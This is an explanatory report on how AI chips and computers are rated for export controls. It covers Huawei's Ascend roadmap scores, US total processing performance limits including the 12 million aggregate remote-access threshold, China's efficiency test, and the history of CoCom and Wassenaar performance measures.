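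Benchmarks set a lower limit on a chip's score. The Huawei and SiliconFlow engineers reported that their 8-bit matrix programs ran at roughly 80% of the 910C's rated speed. If they measured correctly, the chip's score must be at least about 9,600, whatever its datasheet lists.

### Huawei's newer figures

Huawei has become more open about its plans since 2025. The table applies BIS's formula to the roadmap that Tom's Hardware published in 2026, taking the higher of the 8-bit and 4-bit scores.

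| Chip | Planned for | 8-bit operations, trillions per second | 4-bit operations, trillions per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 9,600 |
| 960PR | Mid-2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 2,400 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 56,000 | 14,400 |
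| 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 112,000 | 38,400 |

On these figures, the Ascend 950 scores about a third lower than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei presents it as an advance because it handles newer 8-bit and 4-bit number formats and has faster links, neither of which raises a chip's TPP. The 960PR scores twice as high as the 960DT because of its 4-bit speed, although the DT has the same 8-bit speed and four times the memory bandwidth. A government that relied on TPP alone would rate the PR as far more dangerous, but the DT would probably be better for training large models.

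Huawei's plans for the 970 have also changed. The first version of its roadmap, from September 2025, listed a speed of 4,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 8,000 trillion at 4 bits, for a score of 32,000. A year later the 8-bit figure was 10% lower, but the score had risen to 56,000.

Such figures are easy to misread. Tom's Hardware, for example, gives the H200 a speed of 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the 960DT's, but that is Nvidia's sparse figure. The 960DT scores 16,000 if Huawei's number is dense, almost level with the H200's 15,832, but only 8,000 if it is sparse. Two governments comparing chips would first need to settle whether each figure is dense or sparse.

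### Peak speed and delivered speed

The 910C scores about 12,000, or 76% of the H100's score. An informal estimate from early 2025, attributed to DeepSeek's engineers, put its actual performance when running models at about 60% of the H100's. The gap between the two percentages has several causes.

TPP adds up all the processing in a package as if it were a single chip, so it doesn't account for the speed of the link between dies. According to the Huawei and SiliconFlow paper, the link between the 910C's two dies carries 270 GB/s in each direction, while each die reads its own memory at 1,600 GB/s. A program that needs data from the other half of the package therefore gets it at about a sixth of the speed, which makes the 910C behave more like two chips than one. Nvidia's B200 also has two dies, but Nvidia advertises 10,000 GB/s between them, and programmers can mostly treat it as one chip.

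Low manufacturing yield is another. Yield is the share of dies that work. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its AI chips to almost 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited an industry estimate that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At those rates, a factory that prints 1,000 dies gets about 400 good ones, enough for 200 two-die packages, of which about 150 work.

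Yield doesn't lower the peak speed of a finished chip, but it affects how many versions of the chip are sold. A manufacturer that needs to use as many dies as it can will sell those with a few faulty cores as slower versions, which is probably why there are so many versions of the 910B. Someone who knows only that a data center has 10,000 910Bs therefore can't calculate its theoretical computing power to within 30%.

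Memory may now vary as well. In November 2026, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that Huawei had told some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory, which US controls make scarce in China. If customers supply different memory, two chips with the same name could differ in memory capacity and bandwidth, and an inspector could no longer learn a chip's full specifications from its model number.

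Software probably matters most. Nvidia's programming tools have had nearly twenty years of development, and most AI programs are written to use them. When Huawei's engineers trained a very large model on about 6,000 Ascend chips in 2025, they at first used 18.9% of the chips' peak speed for the model's own arithmetic. Months of work on the software raised this to 30.0%, which is 59% more output from the same hardware. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, failed despite help from a Huawei team on site, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for the training.

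So TPP overstates what most users get from an Ascend chip. But a rating based on delivered speed would be worse for rival states. It would rise whenever an engineer improved a program, so Huawei's chips would have needed a new rating halfway through that project. A state could also get a low rating for its chips by submitting them with poor software and improving it afterwards.

Peak speed avoids both problems, and inspectors from either side can check it on a sample chip. It is also safer for an agreement meant to limit danger, because it is an upper bound that better software can approach but not exceed. Its drawback, as the H20 shows, is that it leaves out memory.

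### China's efficiency test for American chips

China has its own way of rating chips. In March 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was advising companies to use chips that met strict energy-efficiency requirements when they built or expanded data centers. The H20, made by the American company Nvidia, did not meet them.

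The test divides a chip's speed by its power consumption. The investment bank Jefferies reportedly put the minimum at 0.5 trillion operations per second for each watt. At 16 bits the H20 does 148 trillion with a maximum power of 400 watts:

148 ÷ 400 = 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt

The H100 scores about 1.41 by the same method, so Nvidia can build an efficient chip. The H20 fails because Nvidia had to cut the H100's speed by 85% to satisfy BIS, while power consumption fell by only 43%. Its large die, fast memory and fast links still use electricity.

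A chip can narrowly pass both governments' tests. A data-center chip like the H20 has to stay below 2,400 TPP to avoid American controls, which limits it to less than 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. To meet the Chinese minimum of 0.5 trillion operations per second per watt, it must use less than 300 watts. Nvidia could have lowered the H20's power limit by about a quarter, and according to the *Financial Times* it could have adjusted the chip to comply, with some loss of performance. The American letters of April 2025 then made the question irrelevant for a while.

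China did not strictly enforce the standard at the time, and its large technology companies kept buying H20s. The standard therefore gave China the option to ban the chip later, much as the Ascend guidance gives Washington grounds for a case it has not yet brought.

China has good reasons to care about electricity, and the test applies to chips from any country. Huawei's 910B passes, with about 0.8 at a commonly reported 400 watts. But the test divides peak speed by power, which puts the H20 at a particular disadvantage because its strength is memory. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese chips used 30% to 50% more electricity than the H20 to generate the same amount of text. By then local governments were subsidizing power for data centers that ran on domestic chips, in some cases cutting their bills by up to half. If saving electricity had been the main aim, a test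 based on text produced per watt would have worked better, and the H20 would have beaten the chips that were replacing it.

### Which measure each side would want

Both governments chose a measure on which the other's product rated poorly. The United States limits the peak speed of the chips China can buy, and its own companies lead on that measure. China set a minimum efficiency that a deliberately weakened American chip could not meet. In a negotiation, however, each side's interests would favor a different measure from the one it uses domestically.

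Suppose the two states discussed a ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, the figure in BIS's January 2026 rule. Nvidia's B200 is well above it. On Huawei's roadmap, the first Ascend chip to exceed it is the 960PR, due in 2027. China could therefore accept the ceiling for a year or so and give up almost nothing, while the United States would give up its best products. Huawei competes by linking together more of its weaker chips. Xu conceded in September 2025 that single Ascend chips could not match Nvidia's, but claimed that Huawei's large systems were the most powerful in the world, according to IEEE ComSoc, an international engineering association's blog. American negotiators would therefore want a limit that counted whole systems.

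A limit on electricity would reverse the positions. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's system of 384 910Cs performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and uses 559 kilowatts. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips performs 180,000 trillion and uses 145 kilowatts, so it does about 2.3 times as much work per unit of power. China has promoted efficiency at home, but it would lose from a treaty that capped the electricity AI data centers use, and Washington might well propose one.

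Neither side is therefore likely to accept the other's preferred measure alone. A rating that recorded each chip's peak speed, memory bandwidth and power consumption would at least let both sides calculate what they would give up under a proposed limit. Most of these figures can be measured on a sample chip, and BIS has already promised in its guidance not to take enforcement action against anyone who obtains an Ascend chip solely to test its capabilities, even if the testing destroys it.

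## From rating chips to adding up computing power

A limit on individual chips does not stop a buyer from collecting a great many of them. In 2023 BIS dealt with that problem indirectly, through the density test, and in January 2025 it began to limit the total. To get the total, an exporter multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's TPP and adds up the results:

aggregate TPP = *n*₁ × TPP₁ + *n*₂ × TPP₂ + …

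TPP had been a threshold for sorting chip models. It now also served as a unit of quantity, so a government could give a country or company an allowance of computing power.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's allowances

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, combined a worldwide licence requirement with limits on quantity. BIS wrote that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and it wanted the largest clusters built where the risk of theft or diversion was low. It therefore set different limits for countries according to their risk. Buyers from close partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan could get chips at home without a quantity limit. China and the other arms-embargoed countries got no allowance, and BIS would presume denial of licence applications for any quantity. Most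 other countries had limits on the combined TPP of their chips.

| Limit | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| One specially approved company in one country, by the end of 2027 | about 5.1 billion | about 320,000 |

BIS would presume approval of licence applications up to a country's allocation. It would refuse applications beyond that, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The approved companies in the last row had their own allowance in return for meeting security conditions.

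The largest cloud companies could get a broader approval that let them place up to 25% of their total AI computing power outside the partner countries, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. The total counted only chips that met the 3A090.a thresholds, including those owned by a company's parents and subsidiaries. A company with 2 billion TPP could therefore keep 500 million outside the partner countries, or about 31,600 H200s, plus any number of H20s, which fell below the thresholds.

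BIS could have kept the national totals itself. Applicants had to add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment and file a separate application for each country with an allocation, according to CustomsMobile. The exception for small purchases was the weak point, because these purchases needed no licence and did not reduce the country's allocation. Thomson Reuters' *Automated Export System (AES) Connectivity* explains that sellers couldn't use the exception through distributors, and that buyers had to notify BIS when they reached 26.9 million TPP. But 100 buyers in one country could together have imported 2.69 billion TPP a year, more than three times the country's three-year allocation.

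Nobody found out how well the accounting would work. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May, after protests from industry and American partners, BIS announced that it would rescind it. When BIS formally removed the text in November 2026, it confirmed that the rule had "never been enforced". By then BIS had used aggregate TPP again, to cap H200 exports to China at half of American shipments.

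### The limit of 12 million

The November rule also introduced a new control based on aggregate TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule had mostly counted chips by where they went or who owned them, whereas the new control counts the computing power that Chinese companies can use remotely. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Each part of that test has a specific meaning:

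- The control covers chips in 3A090 (except the separate memory in 3A090.c), computers in 4A090, the matching ".z" products, and related software and technology.
- The data center can be in any foreign country. National Law Review (2026) points out that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the control does not cover a Chinese company that rents them there.
- Linked data centers are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. A digital connection between them is enough, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one system between two buildings.
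- The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or group D:5. The group has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran.
- Access can be indirect. Holland & Knight gives BIS's example of a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
- Knowledge has the broad meaning that BIS relied on in its Ascend guidance. If a data center can't or won't supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows, unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

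The control can apply to a chip that never moves. If a data center in Jakarta bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for American operators. Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue.

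It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H200s at one site. Each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. WilmerHale and several other law firms describe the limit as applying to "companies", which suggests a combined total, but BIS's preamble refers to "an entity". BIS probably intended a combined total, since the control would otherwise be easy to avoid by using several customers. A cautious operator would add up the computing power rented by all of them.

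An older control applies alongside the new one and has no minimum. By BIS's current reading, a supplier has needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of its computing power. The two tests can give opposite answers:

| Data center | Rented to a Chinese company | Aggregate TPP rented | Over 12 million? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
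| 100 H200s | 60 | 949,920 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 H200s | 758 | 12,000,656 | Yes | No |

Either result is enough to require a licence. The percentage test covers small facilities built for one Chinese customer, and the sum covers large rentals that take up only a tiny part of an even larger facility.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The limit does not apply to computing power used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok or suggests products in an online shop. BIS considers such systems less of a threat. The system must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and must base its suggestions on users' behaviour, their past transactions or the features of the items. Somebody must also report the arrangement to BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns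 Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exemption does not cover systems that include generative models.

Like the exemption for gaming cards, this one depends on purpose, but the purpose can change much faster. An H200 can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model that night, and nothing about the chip would show the change in use. The exemption may also become harder to apply as companies build generative models into their recommendation software.

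The law firms' summaries differ on how the exemption treats mixed use. Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 H200s for recommendations and 100 for training. Holland & Knight describes an exemption for the computing power provided exclusively for recommendations, which would leave 1.6 million TPP to count. WilmerHale describes one that applies when the data center provides computing power "only" for a recommender system. On that reading, the 100 training chips could make all 17.4 million TPP count.

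### Counting to 12 million

The H200's score of 15,832 puts the boundary between 757 chips and 758:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

The B200 scores 36,000 in a standard eight-chip server, so 333 of them stay within the limit (11,988,000) and 334 exceed it (12,024,000). The more recent B300 scores 54,000 in the same kind of server:

222 × 54,000 = 11,988,000

223 × 54,000 = 12,042,000

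The National Law Review article gives the same numbers for single chips but is probably wrong about Nvidia's newest racks. It multiplies 54,000, the score of the server version, by the 72 chips in a GB300 NVL72 rack and concludes that three racks, at about 11.7 million, are within the limit. Nvidia rates the chips in that rack higher, at 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second each, which makes 60,000 TPP per chip and 4.32 million per rack. Three racks would then total 12.96 million, which is over the limit. An operator who used the lower score would rent out the third rack without realizing that it needed a licence.

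The limit is low by industry standards. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence, although that rule counted purchases, whereas the limit applies to access at a given time.

### Whether an H20 counts

The H20 scores 2,368 and falls outside 3A090, so a supplier doesn't need a licence under this control to send one to a data center. That doesn't settle whether H20s already there count towards the 12 million. Counting them would affect the next shipment of H200s.

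The National Law Review article describes aggregate TPP as the sum across "all the chips in a group". WilmerHale describes it as the sum of the "advanced chips and listed equipment", which would exclude the H20. WilmerHale's version fits the rest of the rule better. BIS says it wants to restrict remote access to advanced semiconductors, and the AI Diffusion Rule's company limit counted only chips in 3A090.a. A sum of all chips would also include the ordinary processors in every server, and few operators have calculated scores for those. So the H20 probably doesn't count, but an operator close to the limit would want BIS to confirm that.

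If rented computing power doesn't count, a Chinese company could rent 50,000 H20s in Malaysia, with a combined 118 million TPP, almost ten times the limit, and still have an official total of zero. The April 2025 letter requires a licence to send H20s to China or to Chinese companies but, as Nvidia described it, not to a Malaysian operator. So a data center in Johor could apparently receive H20s without a licence and use them to serve customers in Shanghai.

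If H20s do count toward the limit, 5,068 of them exceed it by themselves. A data center that already rents 700 H200s to Chinese customers could add only 387 H20s before its next order of controlled chips needed a licence. Counting weak chips closes the gap but makes the total depend on hardware that BIS otherwise does not control.

### Where the sum misleads

Adding up TPP works best for identical chips that do separate jobs. For example, 700 H200s can answer about 700 times as many users' questions as one H200. The sum is less reliable when chips have to work together or when they differ.

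**Networking.** Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 758 H200s, and each training step processes 4 million tokens. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the calculation takes about 5.6 seconds. If half the chips are in another city, the two sites must exchange about 140 GB of corrections to the model at each step. This takes 11.2 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, so even if the exchange and the calculation run at the same time, the company trains at half the speed it would reach in one building. The aggregate TPP is the same either way. Engineers can reduce the loss by exchanging corrections less often, which is one reason for BIS to count digitally linked sites together.

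**Memory.** The table compares the largest groups of identical chips that fit within 12 million, and includes the H20 as if it counted.

| Chip | Number | 8-bit operations, trillions per second | Combined memory bandwidth, millions of GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 5,067 | 1,499,832 | 20.3 |
| H200 | 757 | 1,498,103 | 3.6 |
| B200 | 333 | 1,498,500 | 2.7 |
| B300 | 222 | 999,000 | 1.8 |

The H200s have twice the memory bandwidth of the B300s, and the H20s have more than eleven times as much, so the groups are far from equal for work limited by memory speed.

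The B300s also have a third less speed at 8 bits. Nvidia made the B300 faster than the B200 only at 4 bits, the precision that sets its TPP. A customer who trains at 8 or 16 bits therefore gets less computing power within the limit by renting the newer chip.

Aggregate TPP measures how fast a group of chips could work, not how long they run. Renting 758 H200s for a day exceeds the limit of 12 million, but renting 757 for a year does not, even though it provides over 360 times as much computing. At the efficiency DeepSeek reached with its H800s, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 would take about five months on 757 H200s. A Chinese company could train a model of that size abroad without exceeding the limit if it used no more than half of the data center. The limit is a much greater obstacle to training the largest models of 2026, which need far more computing.

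The phrase "access to" is also ambiguous when customers share chips. Cloud customers often draw on a common pool and use only part of it at once. If a Chinese customer can use any of 10,000 H200s but never more than 500 at a time, the phrase could refer to either number. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider using their public comments to address the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity.

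When a job gives every chip in a mixed group the same amount of work, the group runs at the pace of its slowest chips. A hundred H200s and a hundred B200s have an aggregate TPP of 5.18 million, but on such a job they perform like 200 H200s, whose aggregate TPP is 3.17 million. Software can give the faster chips more work, which is easier within one manufacturer's range than between Nvidia's chips and AMD's. If the group combines H200s and B300s, no program can reach the aggregate TPP, because that total adds the B300's speed at 4 bits to the H200's at 8 or 16.

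### The case for a simple sum

Most of these errors go in the same direction. If *u* is the share of its rated speed that each type of chip reaches in practice, the work that a group does is:

useful work = *n*₁ × TPP₁ × *u*₁ + *n*₂ × TPP₂ × *u*₂ + …

Since *u* can't exceed 1, aggregate TPP is an upper bound for a data center, just as peak speed is for a single chip. The sum is therefore a safe measure for a limit on arithmetic, but not for a limit on work that depends on memory.

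A more realistic total would have the drawbacks of any rating based on delivered speed, and inspectors would have to measure *u* separately at every site. With a simple sum, two people with the same list of chips and the same datasheets get the same answer without needing to know what the chips are doing.

The sum's inaccuracy also matters less when clusters are far above or below the limit. If a cluster's total is a hundred times the limit, or a hundredth of it, losing half its speed to slow links doesn't change whether it is dangerous. But with a limit as low as 12 million, many ordinary cloud companies will be close enough for the inaccuracy to matter.

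### What an auditor could check

An auditor would start by getting a list of chips by exact part number from the operator, counting the racks, opening a sample of servers and comparing serial numbers with purchase records. Multiplying the number of each type of chip by its published score and adding the results gives the site's total. If that is 12 million or less and the site has no links to other sites, the auditor can stop, because no customer could have access to more.

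Electricity use is a poor substitute for this count. At full power, 758 H200s use about 530 kilowatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review article. A site can exceed the new limit using about a twentieth of that power.

Auditors could check the number of chips on site against sales records, including the monthly reports that suppliers file on licence-free shipments to the five newly controlled countries. These reports include the product name and part number, TPP, quantity, transaction date and end users, according to another law firm's summary in National Law Review (2026). Suppliers file no such monthly report for other sales under the new control, so their own records matter more for those sales.

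Above 12 million in total, the auditor has to find out who uses the chips, and that information comes mostly from the operator:

| What the auditor needs to know | Evidence | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips each customer can use | Contracts, bills, scheduling logs | Operator |
| Who owns the customer | Company registers, the operator's customer checks | Operator, customer and foreign registries |
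| Whether the customer works for someone else | The customer's own contracts | Customer |
| Whether sites work as one system | Network plans, traffic records | Operator |
| Whether a recommender system is the only use | Software and job records | Operator and customer |

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping separate servers for Chinese customers. The auditor could then count those servers directly instead of relying on scheduling logs, but would still need to check that the customers using the other servers were who they claimed to be.

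BIS makes the supplier responsible for much of this checking. Nvidia or a server maker has to obtain the data center's records of its customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. An honest operator has a good reason to keep these records, since it may otherwise get no more chips, but a dishonest one can hand over false records. A chip seller has limited means of detecting a shell company two steps away. BIS could also ask for the scheduling logs, but the operator's own software generates them, so they could be falsified too.

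Two rival states could count each other's chips more easily than they could check each other's customer lists. A limit on the total computing power in a building or a country would require only counting chips. The 12 million limit also requires checking customers, because whether the same 758 chips need a licence depends on who logs in.

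## Computer performance ratings that several states agreed on

The United States and its allies had a shared rating for computers three decades before BIS wrote one for AI chips. They used it in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western governments restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed on one in December 1995.

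That successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, now has 42 members. Russia has belonged from the start, and China has never joined. Any CoCom member could block another member's sale of a listed item to a communist country. Wassenaar members agree only on the list, and each decides for itself which sales to license.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

The shared rating was called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), and its unit was a million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Commerce Department began using it in 1991. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced it, sets out both the old method and the new one. The old method had three steps:

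1. Find the top speed *R*, in millions of operations per second, of each "computing element", typically a unit that does arithmetic or logic.
2. Adjust for the length of the numbers: theoretical performance = *R* × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96).
3. Add up the elements that can work at the same time, counting the fastest in full and the others at a discount.

The adjustment in step 2 is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. TPP gives shorter numbers less weight than CTP does. If a chip runs four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, its TPP is the same at both lengths, but its CTP is twice as high at 16 bits.

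The discount in step 3 depended on how the elements were connected. If they shared memory, each one after the first counted at 75%. If they did not, the share fell from 75% for the first few dozen to 30% for those beyond the 256th, and it could fall further if the links carried less than 20 megabytes per second. Take 64 single-element processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each, with separate memories and fast links:

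1,000 + (31 × 750) + (32 × 600) = 43,450 MTOPS

A plain sum would give 64,000. CTP therefore allowed for the losses that occur when many processors work together, which aggregate TPP ignores.

TPP keeps other parts of the CTP method. Like TPP, CTP used speeds that the manufacturer certified, and it used the longer length when an operation mixed numbers of two lengths.

### Desktop computers reach the limit

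In January 1996 the US sorted countries into four tiers. The third contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to ship computers rated above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in these countries, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. A 1997 law also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping "high performance" computers to the third tier. The notification level started at 2,000 MTOPS, and if another agency objected within 10 days, the sale needed a licence.

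Apple launched a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, in August 1999. Its processor had a unit that could add and multiply four pairs of 32-bit numbers in each clock cycle. CTP treated the adding and the multiplying as separate elements. For the 450-megahertz model:

450 × 4 × 2/3 = 1,200 MTOPS for either one

1,200 + (0.75 × 1,200) = 2,100 MTOPS for both

This one unit had pushed a computer for graphic designers past a level meant for supercomputers. Apple ran an advertisement about it that showed tanks surrounding the computer. The government had foreseen the problem. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), describes the executive branch's July 1999 plan to raise the levels. But the 1997 law required a 180-day wait before any change to the notification level took effect,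 so the old level applied until January 2000.

The table shows the main levels. The American levels are licensing levels for the third tier, and the later Wassenaar levels are in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), the unit that replaced MTOPS.

| Date | Level | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) | US |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (civilian), 6,500 (military) | US |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian), 12,500 (military) | US |
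| August 2000 | 28,000 | US |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | US |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | US |
| December 2002 | 190,000, up from 28,000 | Wassenaar |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar |
| December 2009 | 1.5 WT | Wassenaar |
| December 2015 | 12.5 WT | Wassenaar |
| December 2021 | 70 WT | Wassenaar |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven American revisions from 1993 to January 2002, which together raised the level nearly a thousandfold, or a doubling about every ten months.

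Officials based the new levels on what they expected to be on sale soon. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the level at 28,000. They picked 190,000 because the industry told them that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers in early 2002. GAO asked the ten manufacturers named in the president's report and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one. A government that relies on exporters to forecast the market will tend to set its limits too high, because exporters gain from every increase.

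### What the reviewers found wrong

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) noted that a higher MTOPS rating meant greater raw speed but not better performance on a given task. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the whole system was ineffective, because a buyer could link many small computers that needed no licence. Engineers had built such clusters from ordinary parts, with a combined performance of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

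Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told GAO that linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost. It warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

By Livermore's estimate, though, clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel machines. Some problems don't divide into parts that separate computers can work on, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. GAO used this point in 2002, when it objected that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build. Its two reports can be reconciled, because the control had stopped working for tasks that suited a cluster but still had some effect on the rest.

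GAO's second complaint in 2000 was that the MTOPS formula depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out the time it took to fetch data from memory, the speed of the processor's internal connections and how machines were linked. Experts who met in 1997 had found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. TPP has the same gap between rating and actual performance, as the H20 showed.

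The Commerce Department's technical advisers looked at three replacements and found faults in all of them:

- **Counting processors** was simple, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor.
- **Power consumption** per MTOPS, a measure Japan used for environmental purposes, varied with the size of the box and the disk drives.
- **A standard benchmark program** gave different results under different operating systems. Industry representatives also expected designers to find ways around any benchmark.

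A Defense Department official suggested a limit based on the bandwidth between processor and memory, an idea the US government applied to AI chips in 2025. GAO also described a proposal to tag exported computers and monitor them remotely. Officials objected that customers might refuse to buy such machines or tamper with the tags.

### Weighted TeraFLOPS

In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments tested computers and reviewed what the government needed to control. They found that CTP overstated the scientific computing power of cheap processors by up to a factor of two, because it counted operations on short numbers. It also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. The US considered these machines more important for national security.

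The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long:

APP = *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *W*₂ × *R*₂ + …

*R* is a processor's peak speed in trillions of these operations per second, and *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor must have at least two vector units and eight vector registers (small, very fast memories) that hold at least 64 numbers each. BIS called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how the two types compared over a range of tasks.

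BIS gave the example of a dual-core Itanium running at 4 gigahertz, which the industry expected by the end of 2007. Its rating of 0.0384 WT implies 32 operations per clock cycle:

32 × 4 billion = 0.128 trillion operations per second

0.128 × 0.3 = 0.0384 WT

A computer needed 20 of these processors to exceed the limit of 0.75 WT, whereas seven vector processors of the same speed would have been enough. The projection was again far too high. The dual-core Itanium that Intel released in 2006 did 8 operations per cycle at 1.6 gigahertz, which gives 0.00384 WT, a tenth of BIS's figure.

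APP does not count processors together if they are connected only by a local network, so a warehouse of networked office computers rates no higher than one of them. This was deliberate. BIS wrote that the 0.75 limit reflected what Chinese engineers had already achieved with clusters of ordinary parts, including some clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The members had given up on controlling such clusters, which GAO considered the most serious problem, and concentrated on specialized machines that few companies could make.

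Like TPP, APP relies on the manufacturer's claims in "a manual or brochure". Companies calculate APP themselves, and Intel publishes the values for its processors based on its own datasheets.

APP is still the agreed rating for computers, but it is almost useless for measuring AI performance. The table treats both chips as non-vector processors and uses Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Dense 64-bit operations, trillions per second | APP, WT | TPP |
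|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 | 20.1 | 15,832 |
| B300 | 1.25 | 0.375 | 54,000 |

The newer chip scores over three times as high as the older one by the American formula, but about a fiftieth as high by the agreed one. In 2005 the members had good reason to leave out operations on short numbers, which then mattered mostly for multimedia programs on cheap processors. Neural networks later made those operations the most valuable ones a chip could do.

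### How the members changed a number

Wassenaar decisions require consensus, so any member can block a change. They are also not legally binding. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) found that some members took up to a year to put an agreed change into national law, and that members applied the controls on powerful computers in significantly different ways.

The US was one of the members that acted independently. In early 2002 the agreed level was 28,000 MTOPS, and that March a rule in the Federal Register (2002) raised several US provisions from 6,500 to that level. But members only have to control listed items, and they can choose how. The US kept computers above 28,000 MTOPS on its list but allowed most of them to go to China or Russia without an individual licence. The limit for these exports was 85,000 MTOPS at first, and 190,000 from January 2002. The US made this increase without the other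 members' consent, and State Department officials told GAO that this could make it harder to reach agreement on other controls.

The other members accepted the American number that December. The US had wanted this decision but took another year to carry it out. BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) dates the change to 10 December 2003.

The members also disagreed about which countries the controls should target. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a separate report on China's semiconductor industry, found that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking equipment, because only the US was concerned about those purchases. American computer makers complained that they bore the cost of such differences. The Congressional Research Service (2006) records their argument that the restrictions only hurt US commercial interests.

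Agreement could be fairly quick once the US had settled on a proposal. Experts had been suggesting replacements for CTP since 1999, but the US took about six years to propose APP and the 0.75 limit, in April 2005. The members accepted both eight months later, in December, and the American rule took effect on 24 April 2006.

Domestic law also caused later delays, because the president has to report to Congress 60 days before raising the computer limit. The members agreed on an increase in December 2009, but the report did not go to Congress until 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. After the December 2015 increase, the report did not go to Congress until 1 June 2016, according to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

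### Russia's veto since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made consensus much harder to reach. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto has kept several proposed items off the Wassenaar list. The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions for smaller matters. Its members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) says they updated the lists that year.

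The other members can't easily remove Russia, because that would also take consensus. According to an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024), Russia is unlikely to vote for its own removal or to leave, since membership lets it veto proposals that could harm its interests.

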